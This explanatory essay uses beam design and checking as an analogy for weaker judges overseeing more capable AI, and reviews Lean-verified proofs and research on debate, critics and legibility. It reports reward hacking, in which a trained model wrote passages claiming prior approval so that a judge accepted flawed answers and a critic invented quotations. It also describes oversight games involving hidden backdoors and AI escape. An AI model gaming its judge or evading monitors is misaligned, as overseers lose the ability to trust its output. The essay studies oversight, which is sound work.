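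A steel beam 8 metres long is fixed rigidly at both ends and carries 20 kilonewtons on every metre. If the ends could rotate freely, the bending in the middle would be 20 × 8² ÷ 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres, which engineers call the free moment. Fixed ends resist some of this bending. For the forces to balance, the bending at each end plus the bending in the middle must equal 160. The designer proposes that each end resists 90, its maximum, which leaves 70 in the middle. The beam can resist 80 there, so it is safe.

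The checker needs only a line of arithmetic and two comparisons. Repeating the analysis could mislead them. The usual elastic method, which assumes that the steel springs back when unloaded, gives about 107 at the ends and 53 in the middle. The ends can resist only 90, so a checker might reject the beam. But the ends would start to yield at 90, and the middle would take the rest. The checker doesn't have to know this, or how the designer arrived at 90 and 70.

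Many sets of forces can balance the loads on a large frame, and finding one that stays within the capacity of every part takes skill or a lot of computing. Once the designer has found one, the checker can confirm it joint by joint with simple sums.

Now suppose the designer overlooked a row of heavy filing cabinets, and the true load is 25 kilonewtons per metre. The free moment rises to 200. The ends still resist 90, which leaves 110 in the middle. The capacity there is only 80, so the beam fails. The checker's arithmetic was correct, but it used the wrong load.

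A companion theorem lets a critic prove that a structure will fail. The critic has to find a way for it to fold in which the falling load releases more energy than the yielding steel absorbs. Suppose the overloaded beam folds at both ends and in the middle, and the middle drops 10 centimetres. The load weighs 200 kilonewtons and falls 5 centimetres on average, which releases 10 kilojoules. The steel absorbs only 8.5 kilojoules at the three folds, so the beam collapses. Under the original load, the same movement would release 8 kilojoules, and the beam would stand. Finding the right way for a complicated building to fold may take an expert, but anyone competent can then check the energy calculation.

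### What the bending check misses

The beam could still fail in ways that comparing bending with capacity would not reveal. The theorem assumes that parts keep their strength as they deform, but the beam's compressed edge could buckle sideways and lose strength. A brittle weld at one end could also crack before the steel around it yields. If both end welds cracked, the middle would have to resist all 160, twice its capacity.

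The comparison also left out shear. Each end of the beam carries half the load, or 80 kilonewtons. A hole cut for a pipe near the end can remove much of the steel that resists shear while hardly affecting the bending capacity. A checker can add a shear limit to the list of conditions, but only if someone knows it belongs there. The limit can also be wrong, as was the one used by the designers of Sleipner A.

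### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians have gone furthest in accepting work they haven't followed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. Alpöge had produced the 17-million-line proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Volunteers confirmed within about a day that it was correct, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The post looks ahead to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas, so the checkers certified the result before those ideas had been explained.

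They could do this because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Writing such proofs used to be slow. People needed about 20 working years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 an AI system wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

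Checking is much faster still. One independently written program checked and accepted the whole Riemann proof in about 28 minutes, according to a log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The volunteers used several programs because a checking program can have faults too. The programs all worked from the same exported file, but different people had written them in different programming languages, which makes a shared error less likely. AI models became very good at finding faults in checking programs in 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner had just built a checker that comes with its own proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

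None of these programs could check whether the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. A person had to read the statement, which takes up about 20 lines according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*. Experts had already examined the definitions those lines rely on, which are in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so the AI system did not choose what it had to prove.

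Even so, a very short statement can go wrong. Artificial Wasteland recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude the number 1, where the function has no value. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so it assigns an arbitrary one at 1. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason. Two other mathematicians pointed out the problem, and the statement now excludes 1.

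Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives examples where much more depends on the statement. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Another company's AI system proved a classification of the finite simple groups, a kind of algebraic object. To be sure what it proved, a reader would have to examine about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

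### How a plan differs from a proof

An AI system could prove in Lean that an 8-metre beam with the stated capacities will carry 20 kilonewtons per metre. The proof would be correct, but the beam would still collapse if the filing cabinets on the floor above were too heavy for it. The conclusion depends on facts that a person has to find out by reading the brief, testing the steel, digging into the ground and asking the client what will go upstairs.

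The statement to be proved is also much harder to write. "This building is safe" means that it will withstand every load it is likely to meet, including those nobody has listed, and that the builders will follow the drawings. In a plan to move a hospital's records, a computer can completely check whether every new record matches the old one. But a program that compares the old and new systems will not detect a third set of records that one clinic keeps on its own computer.

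An error in a formal statement is also less dangerous if it makes the statement false, because the AI system will then fail to find a valid proof. An omission that makes the task easier is more dangerous. Leaving the filing cabinets out of the loads makes the beam easier to design, and nothing in the calculation shows that anything is missing.

Formal checking is therefore most useful for the long chains of deduction in the middle of a plan, which are the hardest part for a less capable person to follow. It can give a checker more time for the loads, the ground and the limits at the start.

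### Experiments with weaker judges

AI researchers have studied this problem as scalable oversight, the study of methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. In *debate*, AI systems argue for and against an answer before the judge. In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer, so the judge is in much the same position as a hospital manager with a single AI-written plan.

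Early experiments favoured debate over consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 and reports that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and the climate. A correct consultant improved their accuracy, but a confidently wrong one sharply reduced it. Debate was more robust.

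In many of those experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. The advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the text too, so part of that advantage came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. A structural checker normally has the drawings and the brief. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a setting closer to the checker's, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

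One copy of a stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison was a consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and Elasky and colleagues measured the capability gap by how many each model could solve alone. They scored the judges out of 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

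| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +7 to +14, depending on the instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1, within chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | 0 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14 |
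| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +16 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections. The size of the gap did not determine whether it helped. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight, benefited. The critic could point to a square that broke a puzzle's proposed rule or an input that made a program produce the wrong output. Such an objection can be hard to find but easy to confirm, like a fold in the overloaded beam.

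Where the critic did not help, it seemed to make the judge less careful. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one. Florida's transport staff similarly left the footbridge's calculations to the independent reviewer.

Letting the proposer and critic answer each other made no measurable difference compared with a single round of criticism, which takes less computation. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The proposer and critic were also the same model, so they would tend to miss the same things.

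People can benefit from AI critics too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which critic models caught more faults in AI-written code than people working without help. Evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also reported faults that did not exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

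### Training a model to satisfy its judge

A check becomes less reliable when the designer learns from it. Developers often train a language model by having another model judge its answers and rewarding the ones the judge accepts. The model can become better at solving problems, but it can also become better at getting flawed answers accepted, which researchers call reward hacking, because both earn the same reward. Unlike the falsification of calculations in Japan, reward hacking doesn't require an intent to deceive.

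*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studied this question with competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The model in training, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell even as the judge accepted more and more of its answers. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all of the model's solutions contained passages written as if the judge or another participant had already approved the solution. The judge's comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Someone who looked only at the approval rate would have thought the model was still improving.

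Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without it; a model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. But accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also needed constraints. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long arguments, so they limited it to 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic began inventing quotations, which the judge often accepted as real. Letting the first model reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness. A 150-word limit would be a serious handicap in engineering, where explaining why a joint will slide can take a page of calculation.

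The experiment also had an answer key to measure the results against, and open-ended plans have none. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefit carries over to such work.

### How large a gap can a judge handle?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is older, but it is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of the capability gap. Language models played four games in which a weaker overseer tried to stop or catch a stronger opponent. The study used people's votes between models' answers to measure general capability as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

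They also modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold. If each of three links succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed 73 per cent of the time. With the best number of links for each game, they estimated these chances of success across a 400-point gap:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
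|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group identify the one player working against it | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so its result is close to having no oversight. More encouragingly, better judges were more successful, while better debaters were no more successful on most of the question sets. Improving the checker therefore helped, and a more capable opponent did not cancel the improvement.

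The figures describe models from early 2025 or before, which researchers had instructed to misbehave in simplified games. They don't measure the chance that a person would catch a flaw in a 2026 model's plan. The hidden faults in the programs, for example, were often obvious to people. But it is plausible that checking becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in capability grows, since this generally happened in all four games.

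None of these studies tested a person judging a long plan from a much more capable designer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight methods in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output.

### Is checking easier than designing?

People who are optimistic about supervising more capable systems usually argue that checking is easier than designing. The beam and the Riemann proof support this argument. Everyday engineering does too, since a short hand calculation gives the shear that the Sleipner computer model got wrong.

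There is some evidence from AI models too. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, but were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time when they judged whether an answer was correct. A model that accepted all of its own answers would be right 60 to 74 per cent of the time, so only the improvement over that reflects any checking.

The counterargument is that checking is easy only when someone has written down every requirement. Otherwise the checker has to work out what is missing, which is a large part of designing. At Ramsgate, for example, the checker needed to realise that the pontoon would roll.

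Specifications turn out to be incomplete even for small, well-defined tasks. When Elasky and colleagues had models debate answers to a set of programming exercises, the debates exposed cases where the tests did not match the written instructions, and the team corrected the set. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes an earlier project that found mistakes in the reference answers to another widely used set. If researchers can't fully specify a function of a few lines, a client is unlikely to do so for a hospital.

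Rejecting a plan is also easier than accepting one. A checker can reject a bridge after finding one overloaded joint, but has to be satisfied about every joint before accepting it. A flaw in the reasoning doesn't always mean the result is wrong, either. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a bad step in a solution may have to solve the whole problem to learn whether the final answer is right, and in that case checking takes as much skill as designing.

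Each side is right about some designs. For a conventional steel frame, engineers have spent more than a century learning what to test, often from collapses, and their codes now list most of it. A competent checker can use that list to judge a design by a much more capable designer. The list is much less complete for a new kind of structure, as it was for steel box girders in 1969. A more capable designer makes this problem worse in one respect, because it can find unusual designs that meet every written condition and are cheaper because they leave out something nobody thought to require.

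An approver can also change the balance by how they treat an incomplete argument. Under the lower-bound theorem, the designer has to supply forces that balance the loads, and a structure without them has not passed. This holds even when a checker can't tell whether an unusual joint is safe and is tempted, as checkers usually are, to assume that the more capable designer has a good reason for it.

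### Requiring a design that others can check

The designer can do much of the work that makes checking possible. A structural designer could be required to hand over a complete set of balancing forces, the capacity of every part, and a list of loads with the page of the brief each came from. The checker would then do sums instead of a full analysis, and could use the time saved to look for loads missing from the list.

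For other plans, the closest equivalent is to divide the work into steps whose results people can observe. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that step-by-step supervision of AI systems has worked well in mathematics, where each step has an answer to verify, but that open-ended work often lacks such answers. A plan's designer can supply some of them by stating what should be true after each step. For example, the step "Move the records for ward 3" is hard to check on its own, but becomes easy to check if the plan adds "after this step, both systems list 4,212 patients for ward 3, and a nurse can open any of their records."

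Researchers have tried to train AI models to write in this way. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model solved school mathematics problems in one of two roles. The helpful role was to convince a smaller model of a correct answer, and the sneaky role was to convince it of a wrong one. The smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and over several rounds the helpful solutions became clearer and better organised.

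This made the model less accurate, an effect the researchers called the legibility tax. It got 60 per cent of the problems right, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger gap in their own version, 22.3 per cent against 57.0. They then used one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that was easier to check, keeping the same answer. This raised accuracy to 56.9 per cent, almost eliminating the tax.

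Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the earlier method did badly partly because its model could not reason before writing. Still, separating the two jobs is sensible, and engineering offices already do something similar when they write up a clean set of calculations after finishing the design.

The rewritten version may not describe how the first model reached its answer. This makes no difference for a set of balancing forces, since the proof works wherever the forces came from. It matters much more when the plan depends on a judgement, such as how long a ward can manage without its records, because a model trained to write convincing explanations could argue persuasively for a bad decision.

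Making a design easier to check can also require more steel. If the 8-metre beam simply rested on its supports, nobody would need to check whether the end joints could resist bending or whether their welds were brittle. But the middle of the beam would then have to resist the whole 160 kilonewton-metres, so it would need twice the bending strength. For an ordinary floor beam, a client might reasonably prefer to pay for a check of the joints. The choice is different for a structure that few people can judge. In Miami, a conventional steel bridge would have been less striking than the concrete truss, but its reviewers would have had long experience of where such bridges fail.
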